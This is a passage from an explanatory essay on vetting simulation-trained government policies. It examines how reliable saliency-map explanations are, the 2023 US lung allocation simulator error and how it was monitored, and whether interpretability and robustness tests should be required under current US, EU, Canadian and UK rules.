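The training method may also partly explain the good fit. The neural network learned partly by imitating three hand-written rules: equal shares, proportional shares and a blend of the two. Training succeeded in seven of the eight runs that used all three rules and a penalty for straying from them, but in none of the 24 runs that lacked the blend or the penalty. The researchers removed the penalty for the second half of training, but a network that had never imitated these rules might be harder to summarise with them.

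Officials could also mistake the policy's protection of the poor for one of its goals. The neural network was trained to maximize average resources, and its objective had no term for equality. In this simulation, helping poor people keeps them contributing, which raises the average. In a simulator where it didn't, the same objective could produce a policy that left them without help.

### Explanations that sound right

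People easily turn a chart into a story that may be false. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined saliency maps, heat maps that show which parts of a picture most affect a neural network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur each small patch of the picture in turn and measure how much the output changes. The researchers surveyed 90 papers on reinforcement learning and collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 of them. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

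They then tested three claims of their own on video games. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular explanation of how trained networks play is that they learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to confirm this. But when the researchers moved the tunnel to another part of the wall, the bright area did not reliably follow, so the map had depended on the location as well as the tunnel.

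Amidar is a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. The maps highlighted the score on the screen, which suggested that the network relied on it. To test this, the researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few moments or showing random numbers. The network played worse, to varying degrees, but the maps hardly changed. Enemies also seemed to grow brighter on the maps as they came near the player. The researchers measured at most a weak relation between brightness and distance, and they found almost none when they moved the enemies to test it.

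These experiments cover two games and one type of network, and most government policies take a list of numbers as input, not a picture. But blurring a patch of the screen has the same weakness as setting a person's resources to zero. Both can create inputs that never occur in the simulator, and the policy's response to such inputs may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

A developer could exploit this weakness. In 2020, the computer scientists Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial ones that two popular explanation methods generate. As a result, the explanations attributed the classifiers' decisions to harmless inputs. An agency that buys a policy should therefore generate its own test cases.

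Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing each one by changing the game. A health department can do the same in its simulator. If a chart suggests that the policy tightens restrictions because hospitals are filling up, the analyst can add hospital beds to the simulated city, run the epidemic again and see whether the policy tightens restrictions later. The simulator produces all the observations, so they stay consistent with one another.

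### Agreement in the weeks that matter

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the policy does. Developers often report it as a single percentage, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose they fit two small decision trees to the city's neural network and compare each tree's recommended restriction levels with the network's over 520 simulated weeks, including 20 crisis weeks when hospitals are nearly full.

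| | Tree A agrees with the network | Tree B agrees with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary weeks | 500 (100%) | 470 (94%) |
| 20 crisis weeks | 4 (20%) | 18 (90%) |
| All 520 weeks | 504 (97%) | 488 (94%) |

Tree A has higher overall fidelity, so an algorithm that minimises the number of mistakes would choose it. But all 16 of its mistakes are in crisis weeks, so an official who relied on it would misjudge the network's advice four times out of five when hospitals are nearly full. Tree B is the better explanation for anyone preparing for an emergency.

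Twenty weeks is a small sample, and tree B's true agreement in a crisis could well be as low as 70 per cent. The developers can easily fix this by starting simulated epidemics in bad conditions until they have a few thousand crisis weeks. They should define a crisis before they compare the trees. Reporting the size of the mistakes also helps, since confusing level 2 with level 3 is less serious than confusing level 0 with level 3.

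### Stability under small changes

Hospitals often correct their figures. Suppose a chart attributes the policy's choice of level 3 mainly to full beds, and then, after a correction from 290 cases to 288, mainly to the time of year. If the policy still chooses level 3, officials have little reason to trust either explanation. A reviewer can test for this by making several hundred changes to the data, each the size of an ordinary reporting error, and counting how often a different input becomes the most important while the action stays the same. The reviewer should also repeat the analysis with new random draws and with other reasonable reference weeks.

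Explanations are often unstable when inputs are similar. In the richest bands of Oin and colleagues' study, equal and proportional shares were almost the same, so quite different weights would have fitted the neural network's behaviour nearly as well. An analyst can deal with this by reporting the two shares together. Stability alone is little evidence that an explanation is correct, though, because a chart that always attributed the policy's decisions to cases would be perfectly stable even if the policy ignored cases.

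### Predicting the next action

An explanation that passes both tests may still not help the people who receive it. Testers can check this directly by showing officials who have the explanation observations from weeks they haven't seen, including plenty of crisis weeks, and asking them to predict what the policy will do. For comparison, a second group should make the same predictions after seeing only a list of past observations and actions. Both groups should do better than someone who always guesses last week's level, which may be right most of the time.

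Researchers have run experiments like this, though not with officials. In 2020, Andrew Anderson, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues reported on 124 people who watched a trained program play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing what kinds of reward the program expected from each move, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than the group that saw neither. But in some situations the people who saw both were worse than everyone else at predicting the program's next move, and using the two explanations together took a lot of mental effort.

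In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five ways of explaining classifiers of text and tabular data helped people predict the classifiers' output. They found clear evidence of this in only a few cases, and people's ratings of the explanations did not show which ones helped. An agency therefore can't tell whether an explanation works by asking officials if it is clear.

Predicting what a policy will do is also different from catching its mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a simple model. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The officials' test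 should therefore include some weeks when the policy's advice is plainly bad, to check whether they would follow it.

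## Introducing the policy and watching what happens

Officials can fully understand a policy and still miss an error in the simulator used to design it. This happened in 2023, when the United States changed how it allocates donated lungs. The new rule was a points score that anyone could work out by hand, and a committee chose its weights with the help of simulations. The designers expected patients with blood type O to receive more transplants, but they received fewer. The committee found the simulator's error only after the rule took effect. Although the rule didn't involve reinforcement learning, the committee relied on a simulator just as users of a learned policy would.

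### How the committee chose the weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for allocating organs. Under its old rule, a donor's lungs were offered to one group of patients after another, and patients with the donor's own blood type generally came before those with a different but compatible one. The new rule puts all compatible patients on one list and ranks them by a score out of 100. Patients get up to 25 points for their risk of dying without a transplant and up to 25 for their expected survival after one. Those under 18 get 20 points, and those a short distance from the donor's hospital get up to 10. Blood type, height, immune sensitivity and having donated an organ are each worth up to 5.

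The weights came partly from a survey of the transplant community (OPTN, 2021). Respondents favoured weighting the two survival measures equally and giving 20 points to children and about 12 to past donors. The committee gave past donors only 5 points because they very rarely need a lung.

Simulations also informed the weights. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched for good ones. Their simulator replayed the waiting list of 2009 to 2011, but each run was slow. The team therefore simulated a sample of random weights and fitted a simple formula to each outcome, such as:

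predicted deaths = c + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + b₆w₆

Here w₁ to w₆ are the weights on six attributes, and the other numbers come from the fit. With formulas like this, a computer could take seconds to find the weights that gave the fewest predicted deaths, within limits on travel and on differences between groups of patients. In the simulation, cutting the weight on distance below about 10 saved few additional lives, but raising it above 10 led to many more deaths. The committee chose 10, which the survey had also favoured. The national transplant registry then simulated several complete versions of the score.

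### The fault in the simulation

Patients with type O blood can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The score gives patients extra points for being hard to match. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) lists the original and corrected points.

| Patient's blood type | Share of donors who are compatible | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
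|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 62% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 86% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Blood type nominally had a weight of 5, but a steep conversion curve left type O patients with less than half a point. A type A patient needed only 0.41 more points for urgency, out of a possible 25, to overtake an otherwise identical type O patient for a type O lung.

The committee considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because the registry's simulation predicted more transplants for type O patients under every version of the score. Nikolaos Trichakis, of the MIT team, said in an MIT Sloan announcement that the new system was projected to be "more equitable across different blood groups".

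The simulation let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the extra type O transplants it predicted could never have happened. The real matching system screened blood types correctly, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. Swanner traces the fault to the simulator's 2021 version and does not make clear whether the 2015 version, which the MIT team used, had the same fault.

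The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. Over the next three months, type O patients received 276 transplants, down from 308 in the previous three, while the numbers rose for every other blood type. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86 to 68 per cent. The committee saw these figures on 13 July, and registry staff found the fault that month while looking for an explanation. The corrected points took effect on 27 September.

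Anyone could see from the score that type O patients got 0.455 points, but not whether that was enough. That depended on who else was waiting, and the committee was using the simulator to find out. A readable score was still easier to fix, because the committee could raise the points for blood type and leave the rest alone.

A basic check of the code, counting the simulated transplants by the blood types of donor and recipient, could have caught the fault before 2023. Incompatible pairings should have appeared only for a few infants, who can accept incompatible organs.

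Another check would have been to re-rank the real lists of patients for recent donors by the new score. The registry did this in 2023 to test the corrected points. The real lists contained only compatible patients, so the same check before March would probably have shown type O patients moving down the lists for type O lungs.

### Who lost from the error

The new score seems to have done well overall. HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* reported that lung transplants rose by 15.9 per cent in the first three months, while the number of patients who died waiting or became too sick for surgery fell from 52 to 30. *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) found that the rate of such deaths and removals was 29 per cent lower in the first year than in the year before. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes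 may explain part of the improvement. Surgeons used about 17 per cent of potential lungs in both years, which suggests that some of the extra transplants came from having more donors.

In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) compared the 201 days before the correction with the 201 days after it, adjusting for urgency, height, transplant centre and other differences between patients. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47 per cent), but it was still only about half the earlier rate for comparable type A patients. Part of the remaining gap is deliberate, because the score gives urgency and expected survival far more weight than blood type.

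Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from March. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and had about five fewer deaths on the waiting list. Patients with types A and B would have had about five more deaths, so total deaths would have been the same. The researchers call the estimate exploratory and work with the registry that ran the faulty simulation.

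Other estimates of the lost transplants differ widely. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024), the network put the loss at roughly 35 in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated 138 in all. The estimate depends on the length of the period and, to a great extent, on the baseline. Type O patients received 32 fewer transplants than in the previous three months, but the total for all patients had grown from about 672 to 780. If type O patients had kept their earlier share of 45.8 per cent, they would have received 357, 81 more than they did.

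The network and the surgeons also disagreed about disclosure. In January 2024 the American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the network had disclosed the error in the middle of a six-month report, "hidden in plain sight". The network replied that its monitoring had worked as intended and that it had informed the people concerned. It refused to publish its analysis of the cause, arguing that confidentiality encourages candour.

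The network had described the fault publicly in August 2023, on the tenth page of Swanner's proposal, but the executive summary mentions only that transplants fell when the simulation had predicted a rise. The surgeons have the stronger case, because the network was preparing similar scores for other organs and outsiders needed to know how the mistake had gone undetected. The network could have protected the staff involved and still published the list of tests the simulator had passed.

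### How much of a fall of 32 could be chance

The number of transplants varies from one quarter to the next even if nothing changes. If transplants happen independently of one another, the variance of a count is about equal to its average. The difference between the two quarters then has a standard deviation of √(308 + 276), or about 24. The fall of 32 is 1.3 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in eleven. If the committee had set a review threshold of two standard deviations, only a fall of about 50 or more, to 258 or lower, would have triggered a review.

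The share of all transplants that went to type O patients is a better measure, because a change in the number of donors affects every blood type. It fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 × (1/672 + 1/780)) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The fall of 10.4 points is four standard errors, which chance would produce less than one time in 10,000. The share would also fall if fewer type O patients were waiting, but they made up about half of the waiting list in both periods.

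The committee could have checked the share every month. If the fall was spread evenly over the three months, the share would have been more than three standard errors down by early May, two months before the committee saw the figures. With 20 groups of patients, monthly checks would raise five or six false alarms a year at a threshold of two standard errors, and about one every three years at a threshold of three.

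The review should compare results with the simulation's prediction as well as with the past. If the simulation had predicted a 10 per cent rise in type O transplants, to 339 (an invented figure), the actual 276 would have been 63 short, or 2.4 standard deviations. That would have been enough to trigger a review on the count alone.

### Steps for introducing a policy

An agency can first run the policy alongside current practice without acting on its recommendations, which engineers call shadow running. For example, a city's program would recommend a restriction level every Monday for several months while health officers continued to set the actual level. The officers should record their decision before they see the program's, or the comparison will partly measure how far they defer to it. Shadow running can expose broken data feeds and recommendations that nobody could carry out, but it can't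 show how the epidemic would have gone under the policy.

Before the policy takes effect, the developers should write down the outcomes they expect for each affected group, as numbers with a range and a date. The lung committee had published its simulated transplant rates and planned to track transplants by blood type, so it could see that the results contradicted the simulation.

The next step is a limited trial, where that is possible and fair. If several regions are willing and nobody knows whether the new policy is better, the agency can draw lots to decide the order in which they start, then compare regions that have started with those that have not. Unlike the experiments with paid participants, such a trial shows how people behave when the stakes are real. It works badly if people or goods move between the regions, as they do between neighbouring cities with different restrictions.

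A small trial can also miss serious harm. A three-month trial of the lung score in one of the network's 11 regions would have covered about 70 transplants, compared with about 60 before. A ten-point fall in the type O share would have been only 1.2 standard errors.

For each review threshold, the agency should name a person who must act by a set deadline and has the power to suspend the policy. It should also keep a fallback ready, usually the old rule, and staff who still know how to run it. The lung network took 76 days after the monitoring report to correct the points. Lyden and colleagues estimated that type O patients were missing about two transplants a week, which comes to about 22 over that time. Returning to the old rule might have undone the fall in deaths. A temporary rule giving type O patients priority for type O lungs could have been a better fallback, if someone had tested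 it in advance.

Later changes to a policy need the same preparation. In November 2025 the network's board voted to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and reduce every other weight, so the weight on blood type fell from 5 to 4.72. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the board used its emergency powers to reduce the number of organs that go to patients out of the official order. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objected that such cases had already fallen back to their earlier level, and that the network had not finished the modelling its lung committee had requested (ISHLT, 2026). If the network had agreed in 2023 how many out-of-order cases would justify emergency action, the two sides would at least have had a common standard.

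### When to set a tested catch rule aside

Tuna managers use an exceptional-circumstances protocol to set out in advance what would justify overriding a catch rule. The ICCAT protocols list three grounds: the stock is in a state that the simulations did not treat as plausible, the data that the rule needs are missing or no longer suitable, or the fleets have caught more than the limit. If scientists find such evidence in their annual check, they judge how serious it is and advise ICCAT's members. The members may keep the rule's catch limit, change it, or have the models revised and the rule tested again.

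A poor survey result is not exceptional if the simulations included years that bad. The scientists have already tested how the rule responds to such years, so the members should accept the cut. Without a protocol, a fleet could call a year exceptional whenever its catch is cut, and conservation groups could do the same whenever the limit rises.

The usual test is whether an observation falls outside the range that contains, say, 95 per cent of the simulated values. If the bluefin rule's ten indices varied independently, at least one would fall outside its range by chance in 40 per cent of years. The scientists therefore have to use judgement, and they may disagree, as they did in 2025 over the new genetic estimate of the western stock. A protocol should state what happens to the catch limit while they decide.

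A city could review its lockdown policy on the same grounds. It would do so if recovered people started catching the disease again and the simulator did not allow for reinfection, if a change in testing meant that case counts could no longer be compared with earlier ones, or if officials repeatedly imposed a different level from the one recommended.

### Policies that cannot be piloted

A finance ministry can rarely charge neighbours different rates of income tax to see which works better. The law may forbid it, and many people would think it unfair. A trial might mislead anyway, as the temporary tax cuts on second homes did in the earlier example.

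The ministry can still do a kind of shadow run by applying the new schedule to last year's tax returns. This would show who would pay more and expose errors, such as a group with an absurdly large bill. The run assumes that everyone earns and reports the same income, so it can't test how people respond to the new schedule.

The ministry can also move to the new schedule in small steps and publish the revenue it expects from each one. Small steps keep the policy closer to past experience and are easier to stop, but they give weaker evidence because the effect of a small rate change can be hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. If the ministry announces the final rates at the start, people may also shift income to years when they will pay less.

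Some responses to the tax take years. People may choose a different career or move a business abroad, and neither would show up in the first year's revenue. The ministry should schedule reviews long after the last step and not treat good early receipts as proof that the simulator was right. Reversing the tax later may not undo the harm, since a business that has moved abroad may stay there.

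## Should interpretability and robustness tests be required?

If a tax schedule drives businesses abroad, monitoring will reveal the loss too late to prevent it. Legislators may therefore want to make agencies check a policy before it takes effect. An interpretability requirement would bar an agency from using a policy its officials can't read. A robustness requirement would let the agency use any policy, readable or not, once it had tested the policy under other assumptions and published the results. A policy can meet one requirement without meeting the other. Anyone could read the lung allocation score, for example, but its designers had relied on a faulty simulator.

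### Whether officials need to understand the policy

The argument for an interpretability requirement has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government owes people reasons for its decisions.
2. Officials can give reasons only if they understand the rule behind a decision.
3. Therefore, a policy that officials can't understand should not advise them.

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Coglianese and Lehr argue that American law does not stop agencies from using algorithms that nobody can fully explain. They mostly discuss predictions about individuals, but one of their examples is a policy chosen by simulation. The federal workplace safety agency would simulate workplaces under many possible limits on a chemical, forecast whether each workplace would obey, and adopt the limit with the best result.

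Coglianese and Lehr accept the first premise but point out that the law requires rather little. The constitutional test for most government action requires only that some valid reason could support the decision. Someone who loses a benefit is owed more. Coglianese and Lehr think the agency should show that person the data it used about them, the algorithm's error rate on test cases and evidence that the program ran correctly. An agency that makes a general rule has to justify its objective and trade-offs and answer serious public comments. Courts don't examine an official's thought process, so Coglianese and Lehr see no need for them to examine an algorithm's inner workings.

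One reply is that the law sets only a minimum. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that transparency duties should rest on direct public participation and community control, not on oversight by experts. On that view, the city owes residents an account they can use to argue with it, even if a judge would accept less. Both sides accept the first premise but disagree about how full an account it requires.

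Coglianese and Lehr reject the second premise. They compare an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a restaurant for storing food too warm has to show that her thermometer is accurate and that she used it properly, but she does not have to explain how it works. Similarly, doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials showed that it helps, although they do not fully know how it works.

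Both comparisons depend on a check against the real world. Anyone can test a thermometer in melting ice, and the lithium trials had real patients. An agency can also check predictions about whether applicants are disabled against cases where it knows the answer. But nobody can observe what would have happened if a city had chosen a different restriction level, so most of the evidence for a simulation-trained policy comes from the simulator that trained it. Coglianese and Lehr excuse agencies from explaining an algorithm's inner workings only if they validate its results. That condition is hard to meet for simulation-trained policies, so their argument supports requiring robustness tests.

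Publishing the objective also doesn't fully explain a decision. A shopkeeper who hears that level 3 maximises a weighted sum of health and income can't tell whether the policy chose it because of a mistake in the hospital figures. Post-hoc explanations may help but can mislead. The city could at least publish each week's observations and let anyone run the policy on altered versions of them.

*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, a law review article, concludes that governments should keep records of an algorithm's objectives and validation, and that they usually don't need to release the code. The second conclusion is less convincing when the algorithm was validated in a simulator, because outsiders who doubt an assumption need to be able to change it and run the simulator again.

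A readable policy doesn't always provide reasons, as the AI Economist's odd tax schedule showed. But reading a policy is a good way to find faults, such as the pandemic policy's reliance on the day number. That is a practical reason to prefer readable policies, even if officials can give adequate reasons for a policy that no one can read.

Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion goes too far. Officials can take an idea from a neural network and then find their own reasons for it, as Koster and colleagues did when they turned their allocator into a one-line rule. Coglianese and Lehr similarly argue that if the algorithm doesn't determine the outcome, the agency can usually justify its decision in another way. Officials may invent that justification afterwards, but the premises still support only the narrower rule that officials should not act on an unreadable policy's output when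 they have no other reason to.

A strict requirement would also need a definition of "readable". A linear formula with 10,000 weights and a decision tree with 1,000 questions could both satisfy a carelessly written law. How much a strict requirement would reduce performance depends on whether Rudin's claim about simple models holds for policies that make a series of decisions, which nobody has measured across government. A less restrictive alternative is to require agencies to publish the best readable policy they could find, its score under the same tests, and their reasons for rejecting it.

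### The case for compulsory robustness tests

A search for policies in a simulator tends to find ones that exploit the simulator's errors, and reading a policy often won't reveal that it does this. The developers are usually best placed to look for such failures, but they have little reason to if the client wants a finished product. The people who would be harmed have no part in the decision. These are ordinary reasons for regulation, similar to the reasons for testing bridges.

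Salesforce commissioned a human rights assessment of the AI Economist from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). In the summary that Salesforce published, BSR warns that officials might trust the simulator's output without outside review or a real-world trial, or reuse the code for another country or disease without the right data. It also warns that a government could cite the simulation to justify loose restrictions that lead to deaths, or strict ones that put people out of work without compensating them.

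BSR also points out that the data weren't broken down by race, gender or age, so a policy could harm one group without anyone noticing. Varying the simulator's parameters would not reveal this. A testing requirement would have to cover results for separate groups, which some simulators, including this one, can't produce. BSR's list, which Salesforce paid for, describes problems that might occur, so it is useful for designing tests but not for estimating how often the problems occur.

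### Objections to compulsory tests

Ordinary policies rarely face tests like these. Gilbert writes that she has more than once watched a handful of men write a policy overnight in Downing Street to be announced in the morning. The government went ahead with the probation reform she describes on a forecast of £10.4 billion in economic benefits, and ending its contracts early cost taxpayers £467 million. If only learned policies need tests, a minister in a hurry will choose an untested policy written by people, which may well be worse.

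Learned policies do give more reason for strictness, though. A learned policy may be chosen from a million candidates by its score in one simulator, so it has had more opportunity than the minister's idea to exploit that simulator's errors. To avoid pushing agencies towards untested alternatives, the requirement could also oblige them to run the existing rule, and any rival proposal they are seriously considering, through the same scenarios. This takes little extra work once the simulator exists.

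Testing also takes time, during which people go without a better policy. Suppose a new policy has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it gains 10 points a week over the old rule. Otherwise it loses 10 points a week until officials notice the fault and withdraw it, which takes them t weeks. Tests last d weeks and catch half of all faults. Testing first is worthwhile if

0.2 × 0.5 × 10 × t > 0.8 × 10 × d

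The left side is the expected loss that the tests prevent, and the right side is the expected gain lost by waiting. This simplifies to t > 8d, so four weeks of testing is worthwhile only if a fault would otherwise last more than 32 weeks. If a faulty policy loses 50 points a week instead of 10, that threshold falls to about six weeks. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would make testing less worthwhile.

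The objection is therefore strong for a policy whose faults show up quickly and do limited damage, but weak for one whose harm appears slowly or can't be undone. An agency can also do much of the work early. For example, a health department can test a lockdown policy years before an epidemic, although it will have to guess what the disease will be like.

Passing a test can also create false confidence. BSR's concern about over-reliance on the simulator also applies to a certificate saying "tested in 1,000 scenarios", since all 1,000 may share a fault. The requirement should therefore be to describe the conditions under which the policy fails, without giving an overall pass mark. A finding such as "hospitals run out of beds if compliance falls below 60 per cent" gives officials something to watch for and is unlikely to be mistaken for a guarantee.

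The objection about who chooses the scenarios is harder to answer. BSR warns of governments "tweaking parameters and outcomes until they achieve the desired outcome", and the health department's three policies show how little tweaking that can take. With one scenario each for full compliance, partial compliance and collapse, policy A had the highest average, 80 points against 78.3 for B. Adding a second collapse scenario with the same scores as the first lowers A's average to 72.5 and B's to 75.8, so B wins. Someone who preferred A could leave out the collapse scenario altogether, and either choice would look reasonable on its own.

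Abolishing the tests would not prevent this, because a developer still chooses the scenario when training and scoring a policy under one set of assumptions. A better safeguard is to let opponents of the policy add scenarios before anyone sees the results. Salesforce made this kind of outside check harder when it left interactive controls out of its public demonstration. It wanted to stop officials from tweaking the trade-offs, but critics could have used the same controls to check the results.

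Agencies should also keep records of every test they run, so that nobody can privately rerun tests until the favoured policy wins. American record-keeping rules may not guarantee this. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material counts as a federal record depends partly on whether the agency relies on it to make decisions. The agency may destroy some intermediate records once it has produced the next version. The guidance mainly concerns chatbots and similar tools, but an agency could easily treat discarded simulation runs the same way.

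### Whether advice needs less testing than automatic action

Letting officials reject a policy's recommendations adds a safeguard that an automatic system lacks only if they reject bad advice at a higher rate than good advice. Suppose a policy gives bad advice in 10 per cent of weeks, and officials reject 20 per cent of its recommendations regardless of quality. They will still follow bad advice in 8 per cent of weeks and reject good advice in 18 per cent.

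BSR says that people often rely too much on AI, but the evidence on public officials is more mixed. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against special deference to computers, but officials may still rely on them too much, because people can also trust human experts too much.

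Some officials do catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in a Pennsylvania county, where a technical fault had corrupted some of the risk scores they saw. The staff were less likely to follow the advice when the score was wrong. Other officials ignore advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions after the state required them to consider risk scores, but gradually returned towards their old habits.

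The call screeners had other information about the family to compare with the score. A health officer who receives the recommendation "level 2" can check the case count, but has no independent evidence of how the epidemic would go under level 1. She may notice an absurd recommendation, but is unlikely to notice one that is slightly wrong every week. All three studies also concern decisions about individuals. Experiments on how officials respond to advice on a general rule seem to be rare.

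In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the promise of oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. A right to refuse an algorithm's recommendations may still be useful, but an agency that wants to test less because officials have this right should first show that they refuse the recommendations they should. It could include some deliberately bad recommendations in a training exercise and count how many the officials refuse.

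Less testing is reasonable when people will rework the output before using it. RAND offered its language model's drafts on violent crime as a starting point for discussion, so people still have to rewrite the provisions and find their own evidence for them. A weekly numerical recommendation leaves officials much less to do, so it needs nearly the same tests as a policy that acts by itself.

### What the rules demand in late 2026

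Most of the six sets of rules in the table were written for predictions about individuals, so several hardly apply to a lockdown policy or a tax schedule.

| Rules | Do they reach advice on general rules? | Must the policy be readable? | Must the agency test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance on high-impact AI | Yes, if the advice is a principal basis for certain federal decisions | No | Yes, but not explicitly under other assumptions |
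| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mostly no, except for safety systems in some infrastructure | No, but users must be able to interpret its output | Yes, including for robustness, from December 2027 |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | No, only decisions about clients | No, but clients must get an explanation | Yes, mainly for bias and unfair outcomes |
| UK Aqua Book | Yes | No | Yes, in proportion to the risk, but as guidance |
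| UK algorithmic transparency standard | Probably, if the tool strongly influences a decision that affects the public | No | No, it requires disclosure |
| US court review | Yes, once a federal agency has made a final rule | No | Not by name, but the agency must justify its model |

The American guidance is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office. It counts AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects such things as individual rights, human health and safety, or critical infrastructure. A federal dam's learned release policy could therefore qualify even though it decides nothing about a named person. The memo explicitly covers reinforcement learning and excludes no system for being too simple. It does exclude systems whose behaviour was defined entirely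 by people, so it would probably not have covered the lung score.

For high-impact uses, OMB requires agencies to run tests that reflect expected real-world results, complete an impact assessment and get a review from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Agencies must also monitor the system afterwards. OMB doesn't tell them to vary the simulator's assumptions or try a rival model, and it asks for more explainable models only "where possible". Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would raise the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

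Much depends on the meaning of "principal basis", and in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) explained how it reads the term for federal hiring. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that an AI's output counts as a principal basis if officials approve it without examining the underlying record. It generally doesn't if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM expects tools that support the evaluation of applicants to fall mostly outside the high-impact category.

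An official can reread an applicant's CV, but she can't evaluate the reasoning of a neural network trained on simulated epidemics. If other agencies adopted OPM's reading, an unreadable simulation-trained policy would usually count as high-impact and need tests, while a readable one might be exempt. That exemption might be too easy to get, because a person can follow every step of a rule without knowing whether the simulator used to develop it was accurate.

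Compliance has been patchy. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the high-impact practices. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax then examined five high-impact uses at the Internal Revenue Service. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the agency had assessed the other three under guidance older than the 2025 memo. Staff said they had checked data quality in all five cases, but the agency had records of the tests for only one.

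The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for a list of high-risk uses. Most of them concern individuals, such as deciding who gets a benefit, a job or a visa. The list also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it could cover part of a reservoir's control system. It doesn't include lockdown policies or tax schedules. Providers of high-risk systems must make them suitably accurate and robust, and transparent enough for users to interpret the output. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

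The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies only to administrative decisions about clients, who may be people or businesses. It covers simple rules as well as AI, even if an officer makes the final decision. A lockdown affects people's rights, but it isn't a decision about a particular client. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily when a system supports "policy decisions".

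In Britain, the Treasury's Aqua Book of 2015 sets out how departments should check the models behind their decisions. It followed an expensive failure in 2012, when modelling errors forced the government to cancel the award of a rail franchise. The book recommends verification, validation and an account of uncertainty, all in proportion to what is at stake, and specifies who is responsible for each. It suits simulation-trained policies better than most AI rules do, because it was written for models that inform government policy. But it is guidance, which a member of the public can't easily enforce. Since 2024, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required central departments to publish descriptions of certain tools, but a department could comply even if it had barely tested the policy it described.

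American courts can review the model behind a federal rule if someone with standing sues. Coglianese and Lehr expect judges to be lenient, and their main example is *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011). The federal fisheries service had listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered, using a model that put their risk of extinction at 26 per cent within 100 years and 70 per cent within 300. Alaska complained that the service had arbitrarily picked one of 31 possible models. The court sided with the service because independent scientists had reviewed the model and Alaska had proposed nothing better.

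The service had done a good deal of robustness testing, running more than 10,000 trials and comparing the models with whale counts from 1994 to 2008. Even the model of a healthy population gave a 29 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years. The case therefore doesn't show that a judge would accept an agency's model without such tests, although Coglianese and Lehr cite research finding that courts usually let agencies skip validation.

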